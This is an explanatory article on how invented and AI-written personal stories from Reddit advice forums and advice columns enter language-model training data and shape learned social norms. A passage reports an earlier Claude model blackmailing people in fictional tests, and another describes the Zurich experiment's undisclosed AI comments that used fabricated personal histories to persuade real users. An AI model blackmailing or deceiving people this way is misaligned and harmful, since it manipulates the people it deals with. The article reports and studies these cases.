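# AI-written and invented personal stories in the text from which models learn human norms

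## How models learn social norms from personal stories and advice forums

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text that people wrote for one another. Much of it is personal. Someone describes a quarrel with a sister or a bad evening at a restaurant, and strangers reply with advice, sympathy or blame. These exchanges record social norms, which are shared expectations about how people should act in a situation, such as telling your host if you will be late. Even when nobody states the norm, the story shows someone breaking it and the replies show what other people think of that.

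The record has two weaknesses. People invented some of these stories long before chatbots existed, and language models now write a growing share of both stories and replies. A fabricated story presents events that did not happen as true, whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI-written text is any text a language model produced, whether or not it is true. Some text is both, but plenty is only one. How much fabrication or AI authorship could affect a model's picture of right and wrong conduct depends on how the stories reach the model and what it can learn from them.

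### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training. Developers gather very large amounts of text, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The model gives a text of n tokens the probability p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁), and pretraining raises that probability for the collected text. The procedure doesn't mark sentences as true or advice as good. If many posts describe a guest who turns up two hours late, and the replies call the guest rude, "rude" becomes a likely continuation of such a story.

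After pretraining, a model can continue a cruel reply as readily as a kind one. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it trains on pairs of answers and shifts toward the one marked as better. Many developers also add midtraining, a shorter stage of training on selected text at the end of pretraining.

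Developers use post-training to shape how a model behaves, and some publish their guidelines, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents cover general principles and hard cases, but they don't list the thousands of small expectations about weddings, shared refrigerators and airplane seats. A model's answers about such things therefore probably come mostly from pretraining. This is an inference from how the stages work, since no developer has traced an assistant's manners back to particular posts.

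### Bulk text and the Reddit licences

Most everyday stories reach a model through web crawls, which are huge collections of public pages copied by automatic programs. Many of the stories come from Reddit, a site made up of thousands of topic forums whose names begin with "r/". The large AI companies do not publish what their training text contains, but Dolma, an open pretraining corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a section of Reddit posts and comments.

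Reddit also sells access to its posts. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported from the company's 2024 stock-market filing that contracts already signed would bring in at least $203 million over two to three years. Reuters had put Google's share at $60 million a year. Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* describes access to Reddit's Data API, a live and structured feed of posts, and lists training among the uses. It adds that the deal does not change Google's existing use of public, crawlable pages, which also includes training. Google was therefore paying for a fresher and more structured supply of text like that it could already collect. OpenAI (2024) announced access to the same feed in May of that year, to show Reddit content in ChatGPT and help its tools "better understand" that content, but its announcement does not mention training.

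By 2026 the future of these deals was less clear. Reddit's shares fell in July on reports that it would not extend its agreement with Google (International Business Times, *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google*, 2026). They had their worst fall ever after the next earnings report brought no new data licences (The Straits Times, *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals*, 2026). Reddit reports licensing income under "other revenue", which it does not break down. Other revenue was $48 million in the third quarter, up 35% on a year earlier, out of total revenue of $895 million (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). If a licence expired, old posts would remain in the archives and crawls that already hold them.

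A licence to use text doesn't establish who wrote it. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), an article from a minor news site, reports that Reddit's rules allow people to write posts with AI, and that Reddit asks for proof that a human runs an account only when it already suspects the account is a bot.

### A forum that puts labels on its judgments

Researchers who study everyday norms have relied heavily on one forum, r/AmItheAsshole, where posters describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum has 2.8 million weekly visitors, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Its rules make it unusually convenient as data. Anyone who replies directly to a post must judge the people in the story by choosing one of four labels, and must explain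 the choice. People can also use a fifth tag, INFO, to ask the poster for more detail. Other users vote the replies up or down, and the reply that ends at the top counts as the community's verdict.

For *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021), Botzer, Gu and Weninger collected 7,500 posts from January 2017 to August 2019, each with at least 50 comments. They found 1,260,818 direct replies with one of the four labels.

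| Label | Meaning | Replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTA ("not the asshole") | The poster is not at fault | 717,006 | 56.9% |
| YTA ("you're the asshole") | The poster is at fault | 372,850 | 29.6% |
| NAH ("no assholes here") | Nobody is at fault | 91,903 | 7.3% |
| ESH ("everyone sucks here") | Everybody is at fault | 79,059 | 6.3% |

"Not at fault" verdicts outnumber "at fault" verdicts by almost two to one. Some of that imbalance surely comes from the format, since the poster is the only witness and chooses what to include. Selecting popular posts may add to it. Botzer and colleagues trained a classifier to tell favourable from unfavourable replies, which it did with 89% accuracy, and ran it on ten other advice, confession and conversation forums. Posts whose top reply sided with the poster tended to have higher scores, so a developer who kept only high-scoring posts would also keep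 a larger share of stories with a sympathetic narrator.

In this collection, posts average 381 words and replies average 57, with about 168 labelled replies per post. An average story therefore comes with roughly 9,600 words of judgment, or 25 times its own length. These were busy threads, and quieter ones are more balanced. When training text keeps the replies together with the post, a popular thread gives a model far more practice in predicting judgments than in predicting events. A corpus that stores every comment as a separate document loses the link between the judgments and the story.

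The verdicts may partly express shared norms and partly the taste of whoever happened to reply. In *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization*, Plepi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict each person's verdict from the story's title and that person's other comments. Their best model was right 86% of the time, and it did just as well on people who were absent from its training data. On stories that were absent, no version reached 70%, which is about what a constant guess of "not at fault" would have scored across their data. Other readers' verdicts on the same story were evidently a much better guide than the history of the person judging. This points to shared norms, though it also shows that those small models were poor at applying a norm to a new case.

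Readers also influence one another. Chen and colleagues gave 2,159 people dilemmas from the forum and asked for a verdict twice. When people learned nothing about others' views between the two verdicts, 5.3% of responses weakened, meaning that the person switched sides or became less confident. When they saw how the forum had split, 15.9% of responses weakened. People on the forum can read earlier replies before writing their own, so a lopsided tally probably overstates how much the same readers would agree if each judged alone.

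### Datasets built to teach or test norms

The second route into models is much narrower. Around 2020 several research groups turned posts like these into datasets made specifically for norms.

For *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) collected 32,766 anecdotes and 626,714 verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole, covering November 2018 to April 2019. Their software discarded deleted and very short posts, extracted the action from each title ("not offering to pick up my friend"), and counted the labels in direct replies. Because posters often edit a story after reading the replies, the team recovered the original wording from copies that a bot leaves in the comments. Models had to predict the distribution of verdicts for each anecdote, so the data preserved disagreement over divisive stories. The median anecdote had eight verdicts, which is a small sample for estimating a distribution.

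Converting forum judgments to data can change their meaning. In one sample post, the poster said "Sorry, not interested" to a salesperson and shut the door, which a friend thought was rude. Scruples put all seven verdicts in a category that means the *other* person was in the wrong, though the readers probably meant only that the poster had done nothing bad. The forum's NTA label covers both meanings, but the conversion had to assign it to a single category.

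Scruples does not verify that the events in its anecdotes happened, although Lourie and colleagues wanted real events because they thought both fiction and nonfiction misrepresent the situations people actually meet. It sorts anecdotes by the tag in the title. Those tagged "AITA", for something the poster did, are "historical", and those tagged "WIBTA" ("would I be..."), for something the poster might do, are "hypothetical". An invented story therefore counts as historical if it is tagged "AITA".

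*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) assembled 104,000 one-sentence situations: about 30,000 post titles from r/AmItheAsshole, 32,000 from r/confessions, 12,000 headlines from the advice column Dear Abby, and 30,000 sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories that crowd workers had made up for an earlier project. It did not use the votes from r/AmItheAsshole. Instead, paid workers read each situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb", phrased as if to explain good conduct to a five-year-old. They produced 292,000 rules, which workers then labelled for such things as legality and social pressure. Rules for the same situation could conflict. For a poster who wanted to uninvite a friend from a wedding, one rule was that whoever pays for a celebration can invite whom they like, and another was that it is tacky to withdraw an invitation.

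A worker who saw only a title could not have been misled by a fabricated plot. The weak point of Social Chemistry 101 is whose norms it records. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* that the annotators were all US residents, most rules had a single annotator, and the work took place between November 2019 and May 2020.

Two better-known projects used the same material. The ETHICS benchmark, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, tests whether a model can predict moral judgments. Its section on commonsense morality combines short scenarios by crowd workers with long posts from r/AmItheAsshole, and it keeps only posts on which at least 95% of voters agreed. That rule produces clear labels but excludes cases in which people dispute the norm. Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, responded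 to descriptions of actions with short judgments such as "it's rude". Its developers trained it on about 1.7 million examples compiled from Social Chemistry 101, Scruples, ETHICS and other datasets.

Today's assistants learn norms mainly from bulk pretraining text and from post-training on their developers' guidelines and examples. Researchers now use the older datasets mostly as tests. Galarnyk and colleagues took 400 rules from Social Chemistry 101 and asked eleven models, the newest from 2024, how many people would agree with each. They concluded that the models' answers came closest to those of younger and wealthier annotators, although three of the eleven matched the lowest income group best. The human answers are an unreliable standard, however, because the annotators agreed with one another no more than would be expected by chance. Other researchers collect new material from the forum,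 as Chen and colleagues did for their 135 dilemmas.

### What a model can learn from one post

In a typical post, invented here for illustration, a woman pays extra for a window seat on a nine-hour flight. A father asks her to trade it for a middle seat eleven rows back so he can sit beside his six-year-old daughter. She refuses, he calls her selfish, and a flight attendant finds another passenger willing to move. Most commenters answer NTA ("not the asshole"), because she paid for the seat and he could have booked two together. A few answer YTA ("you're the asshole"), because a frightened child matters more than a view.

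The post is also evidence of how common the situation is. A model trained on hundreds of stories about seat disputes will treat them as an ordinary part of flying. Even if every story were honest, the model would somewhat overestimate how common these disputes are, because hardly anyone posts about a flight without one.

It also describes how people behave once the situation arises. The father offers a worse seat in exchange and turns to insults when that fails, and then the attendant steps in. A model that predicts such text well has learned a sort of script for the scene, which it can use when a user asks what is likely to happen.

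Readers also give a verdict, mostly siding with the woman, and their reasons can apply to more cases than the verdict does. "She paid for it" applies equally to a reserved table or a parking space, and "he could have planned ahead" to a great many requests for favours. A model that learned only the verdict would have much less to help it judge an unfamiliar case.

The same separation works in symbols. Write s for the situation, a for what people did in it, v for the verdict and r for the reasons. The probability of the whole thread is then

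p(s, a, v, r) = p(s) · p(a | s) · p(v | s, a) · p(r | s, a, v).

No model stores these four factors separately, but the formula shows which ones a fabrication distorts. If the father never existed, the post is no evidence that fathers make such requests or take refusal badly, which makes estimates of the first two factors less reliable. The last two factors concern what readers think *given* the story. People who believed the post and answered sincerely still revealed how they judge that kind of refusal, much as they would have in reply to a hypothetical question. An AI-written verdict, by contrast, weakens the evidence of what people think but doesn't affect the evidence about events.

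| | Human verdict | AI verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Genuine story** | Evidence of what happened and of how people judge it | Evidence of what happened; the judgment is a model's prediction of what people would think |
| **Fabricated story** | No evidence of events, but real evidence of how people judge the case as described | Direct evidence of neither; any norms in it come second-hand, from what the story's author and the model had already absorbed |

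Real threads can fit more than one category, since a single post can receive both human and AI verdicts, and a true account can contain an invented detail.

The rows of the table depend on whether the events took place, regardless of who wrote the text. If the woman's flight was real and she asked a chatbot to tidy her account before posting it, the post is AI-written but also a genuine story, so it belongs in the top row. If she invented the flight and typed every word herself, the post belongs in the bottom row. A chatbot may remove the detail that decides the verdict, such as whether the father asked politely, and readers then judge a slightly different event, but the flight, the request and the refusal remain real. A detector, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-written, cannot distinguish true stories from invented ones. Even a perfect detector would flag the tidied true account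 and not the invented one she typed herself.

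## Three views on whether fabricated stories matter

Researchers, forum moderators and AI developers disagree about how much fabricated and AI-written stories harm later models. Some think AI text is altering a record of ordinary conduct that nobody could rebuild. Others think the effect is too small to matter much. A third group thinks the record was always a poor source for learning norms, and that invented stories can be a better one.

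Very little of the published argument is about everyday anecdotes. Most of it is about synthetic text in general, running forums, or training assistants. The numbered arguments here extend that work to stories about late guests and airplane seats, so an author who supports one premise may not have endorsed the conclusion.

### View one: the record is hard to replace

1. Ordinary people's stories and replies are good evidence of how people behave and what they expect of one another, and no other source could replace them.
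2. AI-written text makes up a growing part of that evidence, and it drives away some of the people who would have written the rest.
3. AI-written stories and verdicts differ from human ones in the conduct they describe and the judgments they reach.
4. Developers will train later models on the altered text, because they can neither remove all of the AI writing nor find enough new human writing.
5. What a model treats as normal conduct depends on that text.

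The conclusion is that later models will have a less accurate picture of how people behave and judge, and that the text they produce will alter the record further.

The closest published statement of the conclusion comes from criminology. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) asks whether AI systems will keep imitating people. They do so now because they learned from human text, but good public text is finite, and companies have begun to generate training data. Campedelli argues that "without sufficient anchoring in human data", the behaviour of models will drift away from human norms, and a mathematical model of repeated training supports the point. The argument covers human behaviour in general, not anecdotes in particular. It is also mainly about text that companies generate on purpose, whereas view one is mostly about AI text that reaches the training data through public websites.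 *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes that second route for model outputs of every kind. The outputs enter public collections of data, later models train on them, and errors and biases could compound from one generation to the next.

Forum moderators give the best account of how AI text displaces human text. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, writes as a researcher and as a moderator of r/AskHistorians, where experts answer questions about history. Reddit's voting favours early answers because they have more time to collect votes, so an AI answer produced in seconds can outrank one that took an expert all evening. Members also increasingly accuse one another of using AI. The accused are often real experts, and some people withdraw from the forum after a false accusation. A forum can therefore lose human writers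 even if very few of its posts are AI-written.

The first of these mechanisms probably matters less on an advice forum. Writing "NTA, you paid for the seat" takes about a minute, so a chatbot's speed is less of an advantage there than in writing about medieval trade. The second could matter more, because someone who has just described a painful family quarrel may leave rather than prove that it happened.

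Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, interviewed fifteen moderators of Reddit communities that restrict AI content. The moderators objected to its poor quality, the loss of human contact, and the extra work of enforcement. A moderator of r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, complained that the poster of an AI-written post hadn't stated a view at all: "This is ChatGPT's view." This moderator valued a post because a particular person held the opinion, which is close to the first premise. But the moderators were defending their own communities, and their accounts are evidence of what happens on a forum. The claim that later models will inherit the change needs separate evidence.

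The first view depends on all its premises. For instance, if AI-written stories described the same conduct and reached the same verdicts as human ones, even a large number of them would do little to distort what a model learns about people.

### View two: the effect is small

1. Developers set an assistant's values mainly in post-training, using material they choose.
2. AI writes only a modest share of the stories from which models learn.
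3. Human text from earlier years remains available, and developers go on training with it.
4. People still write most of the verdicts, and a sincere verdict shows how people judge even when the story is false.

Conclusion: fabricated and AI-written stories change a model's conduct very little.

These premises depend less on one another. If the first is true without exception, the other three hardly matter, but they still limit the damage if it is false.

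The fullest defence of the third premise is a paper by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety that can follow when each generation of models trains on text from earlier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of it, some of which conflict. They argue that the most alarming results depend on an unrealistic set-up, in which researchers discard all existing data after each generation and train the next model only on its predecessor's output. Real developers keep their old data and add new AI text to it, and the leading laboratories already hold large collections of human writing. Under these conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited decline in a model's average performance. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*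 (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for networks of models that learn from one another, finding that even a model trained only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if its sources are stable.

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that they expect models to lose some of the rarer kinds of human text, though they can't say how much or how quickly. Neither paper is about norms, but such a loss would matter a good deal for them, and an average can hide it. A model might predict web text as well as ever overall but no longer capture what a small religious community expects of a wedding guest.

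The third premise also assumes that old text describes norms people still hold. An archive from 2015 covers late guests, but not whether it is rude to send a condolence note that a chatbot wrote. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, take this objection further. They define delegation as acting on an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or thought of one's own. For example, a man might ask a chatbot whether to forgive a friend, do as it suggests, and later write an honest post about it in his own words. The conduct he describes would still have come partly from a model. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that old archives, filters and newly commissioned writing can keep a training collection clean but "cannot restore the independence of the behaviour that produces it". They are writing about advice and decisions in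 general, and they say that nobody yet knows how common delegation is.

Defenders of view two can cite developers in support of the first premise. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes the model's behaviour, though it admits that the behaviour may not always match the document. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed several open models through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning largely settled the values they expressed, while preference optimization on standard datasets changed little afterwards. But the study measured values as stances on public controversies such as immigration and abortion, which are quite different from everyday norms such as table manners. It also deliberately left out pretraining, so it shows which part of post-training matters most, but not whether post-training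 as a whole outweighs pretraining.

*Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) offers a different kind of support. It compares four models' answers to thousands of posts from r/relationship_advice with the forum's top replies. The models recognized many of the same harms as the commenters but were much less willing to tell the poster to leave. If they had simply absorbed the forum's verdicts, their advice would presumably have been more like the forum's. Safety training is one plausible reason for the difference. Van Nuenen also mentions the general design of assistants and the averaging of many sources in the training text, and the averaging would put the cause back in pretraining.

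Anthropic's own researchers have supplied evidence on the other side. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues examine why an earlier Claude model blackmailed people in fictional tests. They think its safety training had covered too few situations of that kind, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining. They studied an AI with access to tools and don't discuss everyday manners. But if the same explanation applies to manners, the first premise is weakest for the many small expectations that developers' guidelines leave out.

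Post-training material can also carry the influence of earlier models. In the study by Bhatia and colleagues, some of the fine-tuning data consisted of people's conversations with an older GPT model, and the models trained on it became more neutral, probably in imitation. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a subtler problem with preference data, which developers treat as independent evidence of what people want. If the raters took some of their opinions from a chatbot, those opinions are mistaken for new human support when the next model is trained. That model then expresses them with more confidence and learns from the people it has influenced. This can happen even when developers choose the training material.

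The second and fourth premises are about quantities. Gilbert, despite her alarm, reports that Reddit has a far lower share of AI text than LinkedIn, and partly credits volunteer moderators. View two therefore depends partly on the work of people who are worried about the problem, and the share could rise if they gave up. The fourth premise protects only the evidence of how people judge, so fabricated stories could still distort the evidence of what people do.

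### View three: the record was never faithful

1. Forum stories and verdicts never gave a fair picture of ordinary life, because people post about conflicts, invent some of them, and vote for confident answers.
2. A story can teach a norm without being true, provided that the situation is believable and the judgment is sound.
3. Writers who choose their cases and explain their judgments can correct faults that a forum leaves in place.
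4. Models that learn from such stories apply the lessons to new situations.

Conclusion: invention is not in itself a defect in training text, and deliberately written stories may teach better norms than collected ones.

Van Nuenen strongly supports the first premise. Voting on r/relationship_advice favors certainty and clear instructions, especially to leave, while ambivalent replies drop out of sight. One man who had saved for years resented that he would pay for most of a house, and wondered whether to break up with his girlfriend. The top reply told him to do it because she deserved someone better. Van Nuenen thinks such advice is probably more extreme than what friends, relatives or strangers would say in person. The advice also assumes that people can afford to leave and have somewhere to go. Still, van Nuenen picked the forum partly because it is extreme, and doesn't propose a replacement.

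A defender of view one can accept all this. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is still useful for noticing a change in weight. Similarly, we may learn more from a forum with a familiar human bias than from one whose bias shifts each time a new model is used to write posts.

Researchers have long relied on something like the second premise. *Social Chemistry 101*, for example, drew rules of thumb from made-up stories. Developers now produce invented text on a much larger scale. Hugging Face's *Cosmopedia* (2024) is a collection of AI-written textbooks, blog posts, stories, forum-style posts and how-to articles. It shows that developers make such text deliberately, but it provides little evidence about moral instruction because it is general training material.

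Kutasov and colleagues' work is much more relevant to the argument. They suspected that their model had learned how AIs behave from science fiction, in which many AIs behave badly. So they had a model write new stories in which an AI acts in accordance with Anthropic's constitution, and training on these reduced misconduct in their tests. For a second dataset, which resembles an advice forum, a model invented users with difficult dilemmas, often ones in which breaking a rule would help the user reach a reasonable goal. The model drafted a reply to each user, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers skipped this rewriting. They concluded that explaining why one action is better than another often teaches more than showing the good action alone.

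These results fall well short of establishing view three's conclusion. The stories were about AIs, and the tests measured such things as blackmail and sabotage. The stories were also openly fictional rather than fabricated. A model may infer from a fake forum post about a father demanding a window seat that fathers often do this, but an obviously fictional story gives it less reason to infer this.

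The third premise also raises the problem of who decides what counts as a fault. A forum records the judgments of many people, even if those people are an unusual sample, while a company's constitution sets out what the company wants. An AI that writes believable stories about weddings learned about weddings from human text. If Campedelli is right about drift, a developer who relied on such stories over successive generations would need to keep checking them against what people actually do.

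View one is about whether a model learns how people behave and what they expect, while view three is mainly about whether it learns to behave well. An assistant that advises someone about missing a cousin's wedding needs both a decent principle and a realistic idea of how the family will take the news. Well-made fiction might improve the assistant's principles but not its sense of how families react, in which case both views would be right.

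### The questions that divide them

Seven factual questions bear on these premises.

1. How much did people invent before chatbots, and how badly did posting and voting distort the rest? A record full of invention would break view one's first premise, that it is good evidence of ordinary conduct. A mostly honest and balanced one would break view three's first premise, that it never gave a fair picture.
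2. How much of the record does AI write now, and is its share growing? A small and steady share would break view one's second premise. A large share of the stories would break view two's second premise, and a large share of the verdicts its fourth.
3. Do AI-written stories and verdicts differ from human ones in their norms, or only in their style? View one's third premise fails if the difference is only one of style. View three's third premise is in trouble if even careful writing and rewriting leave the same slant.
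4. Do models keep rare situations and minority customs when AI text accumulates beside old human text? If they don't, the old text in view two's third premise offers much less protection than its holders expect.
5. Do stories in the pretraining text still affect an assistant after post-training? A substantial effect would break view two's first premise, and no effect would break view one's fifth. View three's fourth premise fails if the lessons of invented stories don't carry over to everyday situations.
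6. Are people's own norms changing, and is AI advice one of the causes? Rapid change would make old text a poor guide to current norms, which undermines view two's third premise. If people increasingly repeat a chatbot's opinions, the fourth suffers as well, because a verdict from a human would no longer be independent evidence of human judgment.
7. Can developers choose training text by who or what wrote it? Reliable selection would break view one's fourth premise, since they could leave the AI writing out and keep collecting new human stories. Without it, view two's third premise secures only the text that people wrote before chatbots.

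## Invented stories before and after chatbots

People have sent invented letters to advice columns almost since the columns began. The *Athenian Mercury*, usually counted as the first, began in London around 1690. In 1693 the writer Elkanah Settle used a false name to send it a letter supporting the editors with learned quotations, and they printed it with thanks. Two months later Settle revealed the trick in a comedy about them. Reagle (2025) traces such hoaxes to the present day in *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?*. A letter about houseplants fooled Ann Landers, one of the most widely read American columnists, in 1978, and one using the plot of a *Simpsons* episode fooled Dear Abby in 2004. Most newspaper editors in a 1991 survey believed that they often received bogus submissions, though the survey also covered letters to the editor and announcements.

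### What the hoaxers admit

In *Help! I Couldn't Stop Writing Fake Dear Prudence Letters That Got Published*, Madison describes sending about 25 invented letters to Slate's advice column from throwaway email accounts, beginning in late 2018. At least twelve got an answer in the column or on its podcast. Madison, a novelist who had grown tired of writing for teenagers, wrote them for pleasure and found that a good letter had to be both plausible and ridiculous. Editing changed the problem in one letter, in which a mother worried that scolding her daughter, who was pretending to be possessed by a demon, would crush the girl's creativity. The podcast version left out this worry, and the columnist then lectured the mother on the value of creativity.

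The best-known hoaxer on Reddit is a cartoonist who calls herself CartoonsHateHer. Reagle counts 77 hoaxes across 16 forums in her handbook on the subject. She told MEL Magazine that she wrote them to amuse herself and her family, and that weddings were her favorite subject because wedding drama is "always slightly believable". In one story, a bride sorted her guests into Hogwarts houses and couldn't see why they complained. Another writer, known only as Valentine, confessed in *AITA for making over 40+ fake posts on reddit?* to inventing more than 40 stories in about a year, though nobody has verified the confession.

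None of this shows what share of the stories is invented. *Scruples*, the dataset of forum anecdotes, took 32,766 stories from six months of posts on r/AmItheAsshole. If a tenth of those were invented, they could have come from about 43 people posting 77 hoaxes each, or from about 3,300 people posting one each. It is not hard to imagine a few thousand bored people doing that on a site of that size. The confessions are therefore about as consistent with a low share of invented stories as with a high one.

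In Pacific Standard's *A 'Scandalous Club' for the 21st Century*, a writer who read r/relationships daily thought some threads looked fake and noticed that the trolls kept to certain themes, such as incest. Most threads were about small things like wedding budgets or childhood sweethearts growing apart. If the writer's impression of the trolls is right, the stories people invented were mostly lurid, and the ordinary ones were mostly honest.

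### The retelling trade

Lurid stories spread furthest. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) describes podcasts with hundreds of thousands of subscribers that do little except read out and discuss Reddit posts. The YouTube channel Mark Narrations has 180 million views, and a TikTok channel with 3.5 million followers uses a machine voice. The posts' writers are not paid and have no control over the retelling.

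Making such a video takes little work. In a chat group for people who run these accounts, VICE found members discussing bots that copy posts from Reddit, a free text-to-speech website, and video-game footage to fill the screen. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers and the AI Tools* describes an industry that sells templates, voiceover tools and advice to people who hope to earn money from YouTube's advertising or TikTok's payments for longer videos, whether or not the stories are true.

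The trade also influences what people post in the forums. Valentine started out listening to Reddit story podcasts. In 2022 a woman posted that a hospital had switched her baby, and over 51 days she reported a lawyer, a private investigator, a settlement and the start of adoption proceedings. She said her husband had recognized their story on Mark Narrations, but Reagle found no such episode. Moderators removed her posts and marked one as a suspected fake, though nobody has proved it was fake.

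What a model learns depends on how often invented stories are copied as well as how many are invented. News sites also retell these posts. Crikey, an Australian news site, found that the Daily Mail, Cosmopolitan and others had repeated an anonymous post without checking it. In the post, a woman said she had discovered six weeks before her wedding that she and her fiancé had the same father. Developers normally remove duplicate documents before training, but Michet points out in *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit* that narrators sometimes change details to avoid detection. A retelling with enough changes could pass as a second, independent case.

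### Votes, accounts and covert marketing

Some people now fabricate posts for business purposes. Reddit users earn points, called karma, when others vote for their posts, and many forums admit only accounts with enough karma. In interviews, moderators told Lloyd and colleagues about automated accounts that post constantly to build karma. A moderator of r/news had dealt with an attempt to "sway a narrative" through accounts that had gained karma from automated comments. On r/CryptoCurrency, promoters had used AI to write what looked like an ordinary user's research into a coin.

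People can also sell accounts that have a respectable history. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* reported that companies were buying accounts and using AI to get their products recommended in threads that rank high on Google. It also mentioned a backlash against people who post ChatGPT stories on r/AITAH, a less strictly moderated offshoot of r/AmItheAsshole. A story about a family quarrel is useful for collecting votes because it takes no expertise to write and nobody can check it.

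It is uncertain how much of this the moderators catch. Seven of the fifteen said that AI content had decreased after their forums made rules about it. One doubted that rules would stop more than the average user, because "Bots obviously don't read rules." Checking a suspicious post takes much longer than generating one, and moderators often watch an account before they accuse anyone. The interviews are good evidence of methods and motives, but weaker evidence about advice forums today, because they date from the summer of 2023 and none of the fifteen was listed as a moderator of r/AmItheAsshole.

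### The University of Zurich experiment

In the best-documented case of AI fabrication on Reddit, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the debate forum r/changemyview from November 2024 to March 2025 without telling anyone there. Posters on the forum award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes the procedure. Software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments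 that had won deltas. The system drafted 16 replies to each post, and a judge model chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content, and the accounts usually waited about 15 minutes before posting.

Personalized replies won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because it dropped posts that later disappeared. If people who deleted their posts were also harder to persuade, the rates are too high. The Decoder reported that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and collected 137 deltas over the whole experiment.

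Many of the comments relied on invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reprinted several. One account posed as a man who had survived statutory rape at fifteen, gave the woman's age and described how she chose her victims. Another criticized Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The experiment didn't vary whether a reply contained a personal history, so it can't show that the false histories were what persuaded people. It does show that they could go undetected, since the team says users never raised the suspicion that AI had written the comments. Reddit did better than its users, removing 21 of the 34 accounts, though the order of events is unclear (Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*).

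In late April 2025, the forum's moderators told its 3.8 million members about the experiment (Ho, 2025). The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended the project, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

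That position didn't last. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Retraction Watch then learned that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reported that the team had decided not to publish and had permanently stopped using the data.

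The community-aligned model learned from comments that had won deltas, on the reasonable assumption that a delta marks a reply that a person found convincing. A developer who used the same method on threads from that winter would also have collected the false histories that real people had awarded deltas. Reddit has since removed those comments, but any copy of the forum made before then may still contain them.

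### What an invented dilemma can still teach

Replies to an invented story can still have value. An advice columnist who wrote as Miss Lonelyhearts once answered a letter that turned out to describe the plot of the television series *Breaking Bad*. She took it at face value, and readers reportedly thought her advice was wise (Poynter).

VICE's *Reading Reddit Drama Helps Some People Leave Bad Relationships* makes a stronger case. One woman had a breakdown over a post that resembled something her partner had done, because commenters called it sexual abuse and she had never thought it counted. She said she had needed the forum to leave him. Ramani Durvasula, a specialist in narcissism in relationships, compares even fictional posts to asking clients what they would tell a friend in the same situation. The question works because clients answer sincerely, even if the friend is imaginary. Sincere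 answers can also be bad. Another woman, whose boyfriend had made her sleep on a mattress on the floor, cried when she saw commenters defend a man with a similar arrangement. But the commenters' judgments caused that harm, and they could have judged a true story the same way.

Gawker's *Enjoy Obviously Fake Advice-Column Letters for What They Are* goes further and argues that the truth of a letter doesn't matter, because its purpose is to give strangers something to be angry about together. That is a fair defence of the letters as entertainment, but it fails when somebody treats one as a report. Madison's last letter was written as a wife whose husband would not take off his Covid mask, even for sex. Tucker Carlson read the invented story out on Fox News as evidence of how millions of people behave, over a caption about terrified liberals who keep their masks on in bed.

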